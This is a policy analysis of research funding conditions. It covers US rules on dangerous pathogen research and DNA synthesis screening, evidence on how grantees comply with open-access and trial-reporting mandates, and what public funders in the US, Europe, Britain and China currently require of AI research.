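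Researchers must halt the work and notify the funder within 24 hours if it turns out that the work may meet the definition of banned research. Violators can lose federal funding immediately and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years, and agencies may treat one researcher's violation as the university's. Recipients must also confirm that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay them, which exposes them to liability for fraud. The university must also evaluate its privately funded life-science projects and report the risky ones every year.

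The penalties apply even to a researcher who fails to recognise an unexpected danger. AI labs often discover what a system can do only after they have trained it, so a duty to keep looking for dangers would suit them. Researchers who may lose five years of funding for missing a danger have a reason to test thoroughly, but they also have a reason to avoid tests if their project must stop when one finds something. A funder could reduce this conflict by requiring specific tests at specific times, so that nobody could gain by avoiding them.

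The health department's preparedness office, ASPR, defends the change in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which calls the earlier policies "multiple, complex and subjective" and the new one a single, clear standard. Few scientists seem to agree that it is clear. Even some who wanted tighter rules fear that the vague wording will complicate matters, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, told reporters that the policy could prove either too loose or too strict. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, quotes him and Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, who thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Other experts, in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next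 Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), warn that it could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak.

Their complaint about wording is well founded. An experiment falls under the ban only if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences", and researchers are supposed to weigh any benefit for new medicines against those consequences. A risk counts as potential if experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". It is sensible for researchers to consider these questions, but they should not have to certify the answers under threat of a five-year ban. Part of the duty therefore cannot be checked, and a cautious university will forbid more than the government intended.

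Uncertainty about the rules has already delayed projects in progress. Huxiu reports that 40 projects halted in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026, and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. NIH told researchers in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that paused work must wait until the agency has set its own requirements. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage (mid-November 2026) and 180 days in another (mid-January 2027). Universities have until January to set up their review committees. Researchers learned the penalty in May 2025 and the general rule more than a year later, before the detailed requirements were set.

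### Buying DNA from suppliers that check

The rule on synthetic DNA requires much less of researchers. Laboratories order pieces of DNA from companies that make any sequence the customer specifies. In 2002 scientists built poliovirus from such pieces, which showed that someone might obtain a dangerous virus without a sample of it. Companies began to screen orders voluntarily, and the government then moved in stages towards making screening a condition of funding (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

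In April 2024 the White House science office told recipients of federal life-science money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed its screening rules. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes this as a condition of receiving research funds. But the system relied on suppliers to declare their own compliance, and a May 2025 executive order required the framework to be revised. A new policy followed on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains how it works.

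Grantees will have to buy only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check who its customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test the suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Machines that print DNA inside the laboratory will also have to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. The penalties include loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, so nobody knows yet how well it works.

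The requirement to buy from certified suppliers is the best designed of the biological conditions. A grants officer who knows no biology can check an invoice against a list of those suppliers. A fairly small number of companies, and the specialists who test them, handle the difficult question of whether a particular sequence is dangerous. Researchers don't have to judge their own work, and they gain little by cheating because the certified suppliers sell the same product.

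The condition does not apply to privately funded laboratories, so suppliers that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to cover every supplier, and points out that a later administration could revise a policy based only on executive authority. Melissa Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, arguing that US requirements could spread screening abroad because foreign suppliers will want access to the American market. Both may be right, since a large supplier might screen everyone for convenience while a small one might build its business on selling without screening.

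### Would the same approach work for AI?

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to both the 2024 rules on synthetic DNA and rules on how government agencies manage AI risks. The DNA rules applied to grants, but the AI rules expressly exempted them, even though advocacy groups had asked the government to include grants, according to Bateyko and Levy. The Trump administration's replacement for the AI rules doesn't apply to grants either.

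One defence of the difference is that biologists can list and count what they need to control. Volunteers sign forms, and viruses have names and sit in particular freezers, so an inspector can ask how many of each there are. A dangerous capability in an AI system is much harder to identify. The flaw-finding lab's agent might fail every test for such a capability in March and pass in April because a student gave it better tools or more time, even though nobody had retrained it.

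The first biological lists were also rough. NIH based its 1976 guidelines on guesses about which experiments might be dangerous, and relaxed them considerably over the next few years as the feared accidents failed to happen. The 2012 list of 15 pathogens and toxins left out every coronavirus, including the one that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak. If funders had waited for a good list, they would have had no rules for decades. AI funders could likewise start with a crude list of capabilities and correct it.

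Galen Cobb (2026) reports in *Washington Update* that the government has replaced its limited list of pathogens with a test based on the potential consequences of the research. The seven outcomes have barely changed since 2012, which suggests that an AI condition should also describe what a system can do rather than name particular models. Without the list, though, biologists disagree about what "significant" and "non-trivial" mean, and tuberculosis researchers cannot proceed with their work. AI funders would face the same dispute from the start, without biology's fifty years of experience with committees, containment levels and trained safety officers to help them settle it.

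A flawed first rule also does more harm in some fields than in others. NIH could relax its guidelines later because they had started out too strict, and an overcautious rule delays research without releasing anything dangerous. An AI rule that starts too lax is harder to correct, because a lab that has put a model online cannot take back the copies people have downloaded.

Viruses also copy themselves, and anyone can download the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. But making the virus still takes DNA, equipment and skill, and the screening rule works because most people have to get the DNA from a supplier. A person who downloads the flaw-finding agent needs only a computer that can run it. An AI condition therefore has to apply mainly before release, while the biological rules can also prevent misuse when someone orders DNA.

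Under the July 2026 policy, a team that wants to build a more transmissible virus cannot use federal money for it, even if a computer produced the design. But the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. For now, a federally funded lab could train a model to design more transmissible viruses and post the model online without breaching the policy. The White House has promised a group to monitor advances where biology and AI meet.

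## What makes grantees keep to a condition?

Nobody knows how many American laboratories fully obey the biosafety rules, which rely largely on institutions to report their own accidents. The best evidence on what makes grantees comply comes from conditions whose breaches an outsider can count, such as requirements to make papers free to read, post the results of clinical trials and share data. A modest penalty that the funder applies routinely seems to work better than a huge one that it hardly ever uses. Penalties do little, however, to prevent the many breaches that stem more from confusion than from defiance.

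### Two funders start withholding money

In April 2008 NIH made it a condition of its grants that researchers submit each accepted paper to PubMed Central, its online archive, where anyone could read it for free within 12 months of publication. When NIH had only asked them to do this, the compliance rate was 19%. According to Poynder's *Open Access Mandates* (2012), compliance reached 49% by the end of 2008, 70% a year later and 75% by 2012. NIH achieved this mainly through outreach and letters, and told Poynder that it kept no statistics on its compliance efforts. *Examining the Impact of the National Institutes of Health Public Access Policy*, an independent study, found 72.4% of a sample of NIH-funded articles from 2009 in the archive, which is close to NIH's own figure.

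Because progress had slowed, NIH (2012) announced that it would start delaying grant payments. Researchers with multi-year grants file a progress report before each new instalment, and the report lists the papers the grant produced. NIH would automatically check the list and email the researcher about any paper that broke the rule. It would withhold the next instalment until the researcher fixed the problem or gave a satisfactory explanation, such as the death of the sole author. The change applied to instalments starting in July 2013 or later.

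Authors reacted before the penalty took effect. In May 2013 they approved more than 10,000 manuscripts for the archive, compared with a monthly average of 5,100 in 2011–12, according to Price's *NIH Sees Surge in Open-Access Manuscripts* (2013). Part of this was probably a backlog of old papers, but the increase lasted. *Public Funding and Open Access to Research* gives monthly averages of 5,158 for 2012, 7,931 for 2013 and 7,057 for 2014. The compliance rate rose less, from 75% to 82% by April 2014, according to Physics Today's *Funding agencies punish researchers who don't comply with open-access policy* (2014).

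The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, had required free access to the research papers it funded since 2006, but in March 2012 only 55% complied. Wellcome then announced that it would withhold the final payment, typically 10% of the grant, from researchers who broke the rule. Bio-IT World's *Wellcome Trust Gets Tough With Grantees Who Spurn Open Access* (2012) adds that papers behind a paywall would no longer count towards a researcher's record in future applications. By April 2014, Wellcome had withheld 63 payments in a year, and compliance had risen to 69%.

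Neither funder had a comparison group, and NIH introduced better tools for tracking papers at about the same time as its penalty. Open access was also spreading independently of these policies. In *Funders' open access mandates*, Céspedes, Hare and colleagues (2026) examined 5 million papers from 36 funders alongside millions of others, and found growth even among papers that reported no funding. But they date the steep growth from 2020, so it can hardly explain why NIH-funded authors doubled their submissions in spring 2013. The threat to their funding explains the doubling much better.

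### Twelve funders compared

Larivière and Sugimoto (2018) compared compliance across 12 funders in Europe and North America that required free access to the research they funded. According to Céspedes and colleagues' summary, compliance was higher in health research and where funders monitored it and attached financial consequences to breaches. It was also higher where funders had a dedicated archive and did not let authors delay depositing their papers.

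NIH funds medical research, runs its own archive and delays payments to grantees who don't comply. These features tend to occur together, so a comparison of a dozen funders can't show how much of NIH's success is due to the delayed payments.

One of the 12, the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, relaxed its rule in 2015, letting researchers archive a paper up to 12 months after publication instead of immediately. Larivière and Sugimoto found that the share of papers it funded that were free to read fell from about 60% in 2014 to 40% in 2017. Scaffidi, Elsolh and colleagues (*Do authors of research funded by the Canadian Institutes of Health Research*, 2021) checked 851 papers by hand and found a smaller fall, from 79.6% to 70.3%. Between 2014–2015 and 2016–2017, the difference was only two points and could easily have been chance. The relaxed rule may therefore have reduced compliance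 a little, or not at all.

Their hand check is more useful as a warning about measurement. It found 179 papers from 2014 that were free to read, 19 of which the software had missed. A funder that relied on the software to impose fines would have wrongly treated about one compliant paper in ten as a breach. Software can recognise a free paper much more easily than a safe experiment, so an AI funder that automated its checks would need to let researchers contest the results.

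### Trial results that never appeared

NIH was much less strict about clinical trials. Researchers must post the results of NIH-funded trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of completion, so that doctors and other researchers can learn about side effects as well as successes. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Ensure That All Clinical Trial* (2022) examined all 72 trials whose results were due in 2019 or 2020. Researchers had posted results on time for 35 trials and late for 12, and had posted none for the other 25.

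NIH's own scientists ran half of the 72 trials and did better than outside institutions. They posted results on time for 20 of their 36 trials, late for 11 and not at all for 5. Universities and other outside institutions posted results on time for 15, late for one and not at all for 20. NIH had sent notices about 15 of the 16 trials with late or missing results run by its own scientists, but about only one of the 21 run by outside institutions. Federal law required NIH to verify that a grantee covered by the reporting law had submitted its results before releasing more money. Yet of the 37 people or institutions responsible for late or missing results, 21 began another NIH-funded trial before submitting those results.

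An NIH official told the auditors that the agency did not restrict funding because that would halt money to the entire institution, and that it preferred to work with university staff. This answer is strange because NIH had been holding up individual grants over missing papers since 2013. The auditors noted that it could also delay the next year of a single award over missing trial results.

The comparison between papers and trials isn't quite fair, because reporting a trial takes far more work than submitting a finished paper. Researchers complained that the website was hard to use and required results in a different format from the one in their proposals. But some evidently could report when pressed. By February 2022, while the auditors were still at work, researchers had posted results for 14 of the 25 missing trials.

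NIH has since adopted an approach closer to the one it uses for papers. It told the auditors that its computers would check progress reports for missing trial results, and that it would withhold the next instalment until the grantee had dealt with the problem. In January 2022 it set out penalties for its own scientists, up to dismissal, and later said that all those with results due had posted them. In March 2023 the HHS Office of Inspector General marked its recommendations as implemented. That confirms that NIH adopted new procedures, but a second count of overdue trials would be better evidence that they work.

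### The arithmetic of a breach

Economists usually analyse penalties in the way that Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, made famous, by treating a breach as a choice with costs and benefits. Suppose a grantee is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average cost of each option. It will comply when

p × S > C

where p is the chance that the funder both finds and punishes a breach, S is what the grantee then loses, and C is the cost of complying. Dividing by S gives the lowest chance of punishment that will deter a breach: p must exceed C/S.

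Suppose the flaw-finding lab has a grant of $1.2 million, and a safety condition requires it to spend $60,000 on isolated machines and a person to test the agents. If the funder's only penalty is to withhold a final payment of 10% of the grant, the share Wellcome withholds, the lab stands to lose $120,000. It will comply only if p is above 60,000/120,000, or 0.5, meaning that it expects the funder to catch and punish more than half of all breaches. Wellcome can do that because anyone can look up whether a paper is free to read, but a funder would struggle to do it for experiments that outsiders can't see.

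If the funder can credibly threaten $40 million of the university's other awards, the threshold falls to 60,000/40,000,000, or 0.0015, so a chance of punishment of about one in 670 is enough. In theory, the funder can then deter nearly everyone with a few inspections.

The bargain works only if the threat is credible. The chance p is the chance that the funder finds the breach multiplied by the chance that it then imposes the penalty. If inspectors find one breach in ten, the university must believe that the funder would impose the $40 million penalty in more than 1.5% of the cases they find. That is a low threshold, but a university that has never seen a funder impose such a penalty over a skipped test may put the chance at zero, and then even a larger penalty wouldn't deter it.

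The penalty for breaking NIH's rule on papers is only a delay, but a computer checks every paper on the list and no official has to decide whether to impose it. If a funder could catch and punish 95% of breaches of the lab's safety condition, any penalty above about $63,000 would be enough to deter the lab.

### Penalties too large to use

Officials have good reasons to avoid the largest penalties. Cutting off a whole university, as the government briefly did to Johns Hopkins, punishes people who did nothing wrong and interferes with the funder's own job of getting research done. The university will appeal, and its representatives in Congress may call, but an official who overlooks a missing form avoids these problems.

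As a penalty grows, universities become less inclined to believe officials will impose it. Making it ten times larger helps only if officials remain more than a tenth as likely to use it. Pasachoff (2014) argues in *Agency Enforcement of Spending Clause Statutes* that agencies are too reluctant to cut off funds and should threaten to do so more often. She may be right about some grants, but an agency that threatens more often will eventually have to carry out a threat, and if it backs down, universities will believe it less than before.

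A large penalty may also fall on someone other than the person who has to comply. The head of the flaw-finding lab has to come up with the $60,000, but the university could lose the $40 million. That threat changes what the lab does only if the university can monitor the lab and make it comply. A smaller penalty on the lab's own grant does not depend on the university's oversight.

Grantees with several funders have another way to avoid a condition. The Scholarly Kitchen's *APC Caps and Bans* (2026) describes how authors can get around one funder's limits on expensive journals when another funder also supports the work. Similarly, the flaw-finding lab might attribute its riskiest experiment to a company's gift, and the public funder would have to go through the accounts to prove otherwise.

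### What the formula leaves out

Compliance more than doubled in the nine months after NIH turned its request for grantees' papers into a requirement, although NIH punished few people, if any. If grantees only compared p × S with C, hardly any would have given NIH their papers before 2013. Some researchers keep to the terms of a grant because they agreed to them. Others may not have taken the request seriously until it became a rule.

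Help from others also mattered. Many journals deposited papers for their authors, and an Elsevier executive estimated in a comment on Poynder's article that more than 60% of the manuscripts in the archive came from journals whose publishers did so. In the formula, these publishers had reduced C almost to zero. According to *Public Funding and Open Access to Research*, researchers who failed to comply mostly blamed lack of time, a frustrating process and confusing journal policies.

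A penalty also can't deter people who have never heard of it. When Nature's reporters told Sheila MacNeil, a tissue engineer at the University of Sheffield, that one of her Wellcome-funded papers should have been free to read, she replied, "This is new to me." Techdirt's *Do Nature's Publishers Even Read Their Own Articles About Open Access?* (2014) quotes the exchange and her remark that agreeing with open access is easier than making it happen. Universities can help inform researchers once they have a reason to. LSHTM's *Wellcome Open Access policy and non-compliance* (2015), a notice from the library of a London medical university, warned researchers in its first line that they could lose up to 10% of a grant.

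The clearest case of muddle comes from Alaska. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, a public council used damages from Exxon to pay for hundreds of research projects, on the understanding that the data would be public. In 2012 the council hired one full-time and three part-time staff to collect the data, who spent two years phoning and emailing researchers and offered to do the formatting themselves. *A funder-imposed data publication requirement seldom inspired data sharing* (Couture, Blake and colleagues, 2018) reports that this effort obtained data from 81 of 315 projects, or 26%, even though a project counted as a success if it produced any data at all.

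Of the 234 projects that yielded no data, only four involved a flat refusal and three a demand for more money. In half the cases the researcher answered at first and then stopped replying, and in another third the team never reached the researcher. Some of those who stopped replying may have been refusing politely. But other data had been lost because files were discarded, technology became obsolete or researchers died, and no penalty in 2012 could have recovered them. The council itself had also collected data in the mid-1990s and then lost the collection.

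The council added formal language on data sharing in 1994, but sharing did not improve. The recovery rate for projects completed after that was 24%, slightly worse than the overall rate. Couture and colleagues doubt that the rule itself discouraged sharing, and suggest that the early researchers had a stronger sense of common purpose after the spill. The recovery rate varied more by field. The team recovered data from 58% of projects in physical oceanography, where instruments often record data in a standard form, but from 10% in social science, where researchers have to protect the people they studied.

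Couture and colleagues recommend both help and stricter consequences, and point to NSF's archive for Arctic research. Its staff help researchers prepare their data, and NSF checks that the data are in the archive before it awards the same researchers more money. This seems the right combination, because the help reduces C, the check raises p, and both come while the researcher still works in the field and answers email.

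### Complying without changing the research

Even perfect compliance with these rules would be weak evidence that a condition can change how scientists work, because a researcher can submit a paper to an archive without changing any experiments. Data sharing takes a bit more work, because someone has to record what each column means. Of the 81 projects that gave the Alaskan team data, 21 had not done this well enough for anyone to publish the data. Some conditions don't require what the funder wants. NIH once asked applicants for its larger grants to submit a data-sharing plan, but *Whose data set is it anyway?* pointed out that a plan does not ensure that anyone sees the data.

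Britain's National Institute for Health Research (NIHR) tried to use its funding to improve gender equality, which is much harder to measure. Under the Athena SWAN charter, universities and their departments earn bronze, silver or gold awards for work on gender equality. They analyse their own staff figures, write a plan and submit both to a panel. In 2011 England's chief medical officer, Sally Davies, announced that NIHR would not expect to shortlist medical schools for its biomedical research centres unless they held at least a silver award. The next round of centres was worth more than £800 million over five years.

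This was a very large penalty that NIHR could actually use. A school without the award would not reach the shortlist, so NIHR did not have to take money from anyone or stop any project. It could check for the award by glancing at a certificate. As the formula predicts, medical schools' applications for awards rose sharply.

Whether women benefited is less certain. *Effect of Athena SWAN funding incentives on women's research leadership* (Ovseiko and colleagues, 2020) found that women held more of the mid-level leadership posts in NIHR's centres after the announcement and received a larger share of the funding. But women were advancing in British medicine anyway. *Positive Action Towards Gender Equality* (Gregory-Smith, 2018) found that women's careers in medical schools improved after 2011, but found no clear sign that they improved more in the schools that did best in Athena SWAN. That doesn't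 prove the incentive failed, because schools without a silver award were presumably working towards one.

The applications also took a lot of work. Caffrey and colleagues (2016) found in *Gender equity programmes in academic medicine* that women did a disproportionate share of it, which did some harm to their careers. A department could therefore earn credit for helping women while adding to their administrative work.

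NIHR dropped its requirement for a particular equality award in September 2020, when the government was trying to reduce bureaucracy in research, though it still expected applicants to show a commitment to equality. Its stated reason was the burden, not evidence that linking the award to funding had failed. An AI safety condition that required a certificate would be open to the same complaint, and a funder that had only counted certificates would have little evidence to defend it.

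## What do funders of AI research require today?

Public funders set few requirements for AI researchers that concern the dangers of AI. In the US, the strictest conditions on an AI lab's research grant concern the lab's ties to China and a few other countries. The European Commission and the Chinese government come closer to imposing a safety duty, through reviews that cover AI and many other things. Funders with a mission to make AI safer mostly pay for research on AI safety.

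### Nine funding calls out of 407

The best evidence on American funding calls comes from Bateyko and Levy, who collected the full text of 40,514 calls issued from 2009 to 2024 on Grants.gov, the government's central website for grants. They searched the text for 13 terms from White House definitions of AI, such as "machine learning" and "foundation model", and found 633 calls. They then read these and discarded the irrelevant ones, such as calls that mentioned machine learning only in a standard appendix, which left 407.

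In 298 of the 407 calls, agencies promoted AI directly by paying for research, training or new tools, or by encouraging partnerships with industry. In the other 109, they suggested AI as a means to another goal. HUD, for example, proposed machine learning as a way to identify tenants at risk of eviction.

Only nine calls set explicit terms for developing or using AI. Some required disclosure. In 2024 an Energy Department programme asked applicants to describe their AI methods and name the people responsible for the work. The health department asked applicants that year to show familiarity with federal principles on safe and responsible AI, which a competent grant writer could do easily. The National Institute of Justice had asked for much more in 2018, when it funded AI tools to combat human trafficking. Teams had to hand over their prototypes at the end of the award so that a third party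 could audit them.

Other agencies discouraged AI or banned some uses of it. The National Endowment for the Humanities discouraged grantees from using generative AI in media projects. The Library of Congress prohibited it in teaching materials, listing ChatGPT and four other tools as examples, but allowed spellcheckers. The Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning in a programme on water pollution. The State Department's human rights bureau first warned applicants that AI projects were rarely competitive, and later told them not to focus on AI without a clear strategic use for human rights.

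The Library of Congress rule is clear, but it wouldn't help with the flaw-finding lab. Like most of the nine, it deals with how grantees use AI in their work, not with what an AI system might do to other people. The trafficking audit is the closest to a safety condition because someone outside the team had to examine the system itself, but that happened after the team had done the research and probably spent most of the money.

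Another State Department programme, which supports American expertise on Eastern Europe, restricted AI-based projects partly because it had nobody who could evaluate them. That is a sensible reason for a programme about Eastern Europe, but a funder of AI research can't use it to restrict AI projects. Its grants officers may also be unable to evaluate them. Bateyko and Levy point out that a 2022 law on AI training for federal employees does not explicitly cover grant specialists.

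The survey contains little information about the main funders of academic AI research. Agencies don't have to upload the full text of their calls to Grants.gov, and NSF and NIH are absent from the data, probably because they publish calls on their own sites. Bateyko and Levy deliberately left out defence and intelligence agencies. They also didn't count general terms, such as rules on data management, unless the agency had indicated that the terms applied to AI.

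A call can reasonably omit rules on AI, since AI may play only a small part in the project. But 25 of the calls concerned fields such as policing, education and healthcare, where a bad prediction can do real harm. In 2016, for instance, the National Institute of Justice sought tools to predict which people on probation or parole would reoffend.

If a federal agency bought such a tool for its own high-impact decisions, current White House rules would require it to assess the effects, test the tool before use and monitor it afterwards. Those rules exempt grants, as the Biden administration's did. The Biden White House suggested that funders adopt its safeguards voluntarily, but Bateyko and Levy found only two passing mentions of grants or other financial assistance in 22 agencies' plans for carrying out the rules. They did find one later call that took up the idea, in which the National Institute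 of Justice told applicants in January 2025 to identify the risks to safety and rights from their study's use of AI. Within months, the White House withdrew the rules on which that wording was based.

### The question Congress told NSF to ask

In August 2022, Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which gave NSF 24 months to start requiring applicants to discuss ethical and societal considerations where these apply (Section 10343). Under the U.S. Code's *Research ethics* section, applicants may describe any "readily foreseeable or quantifiable risks to society", including ways others could misuse the results, and may set out a plan to reduce those risks. NSF's director must evaluate the answers, taking reviewers' views into account, and factor them into funding decisions "as deemed necessary".

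This would improve on the broader impacts criterion, under which applicants need to discuss only benefits. The flaw-finding lab could hardly ignore the risk that criminals would use its agents. But Congress lets applicants avoid discussing risks by asserting that none are apparent. Congress also created only a review criterion, so the lab's plan would not bind the lab unless NSF wrote the plan into the award. Once the project is under way, the U.S. Code requires NSF only to "encourage" researchers to update their account of the risks in their annual reports. A lab could therefore leave out that its agents had turned out far more capable than expected.

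The deadline passed in August 2024, but that autumn NSF was still asking the public how to carry out the instruction, and it took comments until 13 December. It wanted to know which research results could seriously harm the public, and what problems might arise if it changed merit review. The *Response to NSF RFI on CHIPS and Science Act* from COGR, an association of research universities, urged NSF to define the risks it had in mind. FASEB, a federation of biological societies, objected that NSF picks reviewers for their knowledge of a scientific field, so they may not be able to judge ethics or security. Cobb reports that FASEB wanted a uniform process outside merit review. Both concerns were reasonable, since the British nanoscientists who had to list risks with little guidance mostly wrote about laboratory safety, and Stanford had to recruit philosophers and sociologists for its panel.

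NSF's *PAPPG 24-1 Supplement 1* says the agency then prepared a new edition of its rulebook for the 2026 fiscal year but deferred it because of President Trump's executive order on grant oversight. NSF published a different draft in June 2026 and hopes to bring the final version into use by about spring 2027 (NSF, 2026). *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) does not list a question about risks to society among the main changes, though the list is selective and the draft may contain one. But more than two years after the deadline, there is little sign that applicants have to answer such a question, and they have no reason to complain about its absence.

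### The conditions NSF does enforce

The CHIPS and Science Act also told NSF to protect research from foreign interference, and NSF's *Important Notice No. 149* (2025) sets out the resulting duties. Senior researchers must complete security training in the year before they apply, and both they and a university official must certify it. Nobody in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program", a foreign recruitment scheme that US law treats as a threat, can hold a senior role on an NSF project. Lead researchers must certify every year whether they belong to one. Universities must report financial support of $50,000 or more from any source associated with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. They must also keep their researchers' foreign contracts and show them to NSF on request.

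These are binding conditions. The reporting duty is a term of every NSF award, NSF can demand the documents or use software to look for researchers' undisclosed ties, and a researcher who breaks the rule on recruitment schemes becomes ineligible. NSF surely managed this but not the ethics question partly because Congress wrote the security provisions more precisely. An official can compare a gift with a $50,000 threshold but would have to decide what counts as "significant societal harm". Somewhat oddly, the flaw-finding lab's university has to tell NSF about a $50,000 gift from a Chinese company, but these rules don't require anyone to report that an agent has broken out of its test machines.

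NSF has also tried to assess the dangers of the research itself. *Getting to ‘Yes’* (Zhang, 2024) describes TRUST, a procedure that NSF began testing on quantum research proposals it was close to funding. Security analysts first check the senior researchers' foreign appointments and look for anything the researchers have failed to disclose. A team of scientists, programme officers and security staff then considers whether the research could have national security applications. If the team is worried, it negotiates a plan with the university, which might have to report more often or give up money from a particular source.

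A funder could use much the same procedure for AI safety. The team would ask how people might misuse the flaw-finding agents, and the lab might agree to report every month and after any escape. NSF said in 2024 that it would consider extending TRUST to AI if the quantum trial went well. But it was "very nervous" about covering all its grants, because it receives more than 43,000 proposals a year and funds more than 11,000.

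Kelvin Droegemeier, who ran the White House science office in President Trump's first term, suggested that applicants would write their proposals to avoid triggering the process, and that the worrying parts would appear only in their annual reports, which get less scrutiny. This would be a serious problem for AI, where even candid applicants may not know what their system will be able to do. Rebecca Keiser, then NSF's head of research security, replied that her office was training programme officers to notice concerns, and that the officers had begun to bring concerns to her.

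Congress asked NSF to draw up a list of sensitive subjects, but NSF decided against it. A group of independent scientists had found that a list could restrict some researchers too much and miss less obvious risks. Judging each case separately avoids these problems but leaves applicants unsure how their proposals will be judged. In August 2026, the UC Office of the President complained that the draft rulebook mentions TRUST without including its criteria or procedures. It asked NSF to publish them and to let researchers correct mistakes before they lose a grant.

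In July 2026 NSF also announced plans for a much blunter rule, which would bar the use of its money for research in collaboration with organisations on certain government blacklists, or with their employees. Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* counts 12 such lists. NSF intends to introduce the ban during the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October. Researchers and universities would have to certify compliance when they apply. A briefing from the law firm Steptoe, *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026), warns that a knowingly false certification could bring liability for fraud, and that "knowingly" includes recklessness.

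A grants officer can check a name against a list without understanding the research, just as with certified DNA suppliers. But these lists suit their purpose less well. Mervis reports in *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* that they omit Tsinghua University, one of China's leading centres of AI research. The UC Office of the President points out that they also name organisations but generally not the people who work for them, so a university may struggle to find out whether a co-author is covered.

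NSF has one term that mentions AI, but it concerns research honesty rather than safety. Since December 2025, NSF's definition of research misconduct has included fabrication, falsification and plagiarism committed with AI tools, according to Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI*. Researchers are therefore responsible for invented data even if a chatbot produced it. R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access while disallowing grant funds* (2026) reports that the draft rulebook drops AI from the definition. This may not matter much, since invented data would presumably still be misconduct.

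NSF's newest AI programme would be a convenient place to add a safety requirement. In September 2026, NSF invited proposals on AI for physical systems as part of X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative that pays teams as they reach milestones. NSF could make passing a safety test one of those milestones, so a team would have to pass before receiving its next payment.

### Robustness in Europe, approvals in Britain

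The European Commission asks about AI in two parts of a Horizon Europe application. One is the ethics self-assessment, which can become part of the grant agreement. The other is the description of the scientific method in the programme's standard application form, where the Commission has asked anyone who develops or uses AI to explain the system's technical robustness. According to the form, systems should cope with failures and errors, work as intended and keep unintended harm to a minimum, in proportion to the risk.

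This question suits the flaw-finding lab better than the one about discrimination, because the lab would have to discuss what happens when an agent goes wrong. Scientific evaluators read the answer, and some of them should know enough to judge it. The Commission also bases the grant agreement's description of the work on the winning proposal, so a specific promise about containment could bind the lab. But the form sets no threshold for robustness, and a robust system is not necessarily safe, since an agent that reliably breaks into computers is more dangerous than one that keeps crashing.

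UKRI leaves more to universities. Its standard terms have long made the university responsible for identifying ethical issues and obtaining any necessary approval before the work begins. An inspector can check compliance when the work needs an approval, as a study of patients does. But the flaw-finding lab may have no approval to obtain, because British ethics committees, like American ones, deal mainly with people and their data. EPSRC also asks researchers, including those working on AI, to anticipate and reflect on the consequences of their work, but an inspector would find it hard to tell whether they had.

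A funder may also have little time to act on a safety problem. UKRI's *Enabling AI adoption across science and engineering* call, closing on 1 December 2026, offers £5 million for projects that apply AI to scientific problems. Each project can cost up to £250,000, of which UKRI pays 80%, and can last up to a year. If UKRI learned of a safety problem from an annual report, the project would already be over, so it would have to settle any safety duty before the project starts.

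### China's ethics committees

China regulates the research directly, whoever pays for it. National measures on science and technology ethics review, in effect since December 2023, require universities, research institutes and companies that work in ethically sensitive areas of AI to set up an ethics committee, which reviews projects before they start. For work on algorithms and AI systems, the committee must consider whether the design is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable, and whether the team has a reasonable plan for emergencies. Controllability is close to what AI safety researchers worry about, and no American review board has to consider it.

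Projects on a government list need a second review by outside experts. The list includes AI systems able to mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety or health is at risk. The first item reflects the government's interest in political control at least as much as any interest in safety. The second might cover the flaw-finding agents if the lab planned to run them on a hospital's network, but perhaps not if it ran them only on test machines. The committee must keep following every project after approval, and must review those on the list at least every six months.

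China's law on scientific and technological progress allows the authorities to end a project that violates research ethics and take back the public money. In serious cases, they can also bar the people responsible from publicly funded research for a time. On paper, this is the closest any of these countries comes to a binding AI safety condition. It has the same weakness as the American biosafety rules, since the review committee usually belongs to the institution that wants to do the research. The term "controllable" is also much vaguer than a dollar threshold.

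In August 2025 the industry ministry published draft ethics rules specifically for AI. The draft provided for specialist centres that could review projects for other organisations, which would help small companies and colleges that lack the experts to staff a committee.

### Funders that buy safety

Two British public bodies fund research meant to make AI safer. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with partners that included the Canadian government and several AI companies. The project began with about £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million for research on keeping AI systems under control and acting as intended. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research, committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical methods for proving that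 an AI system's actions will stay within set limits.

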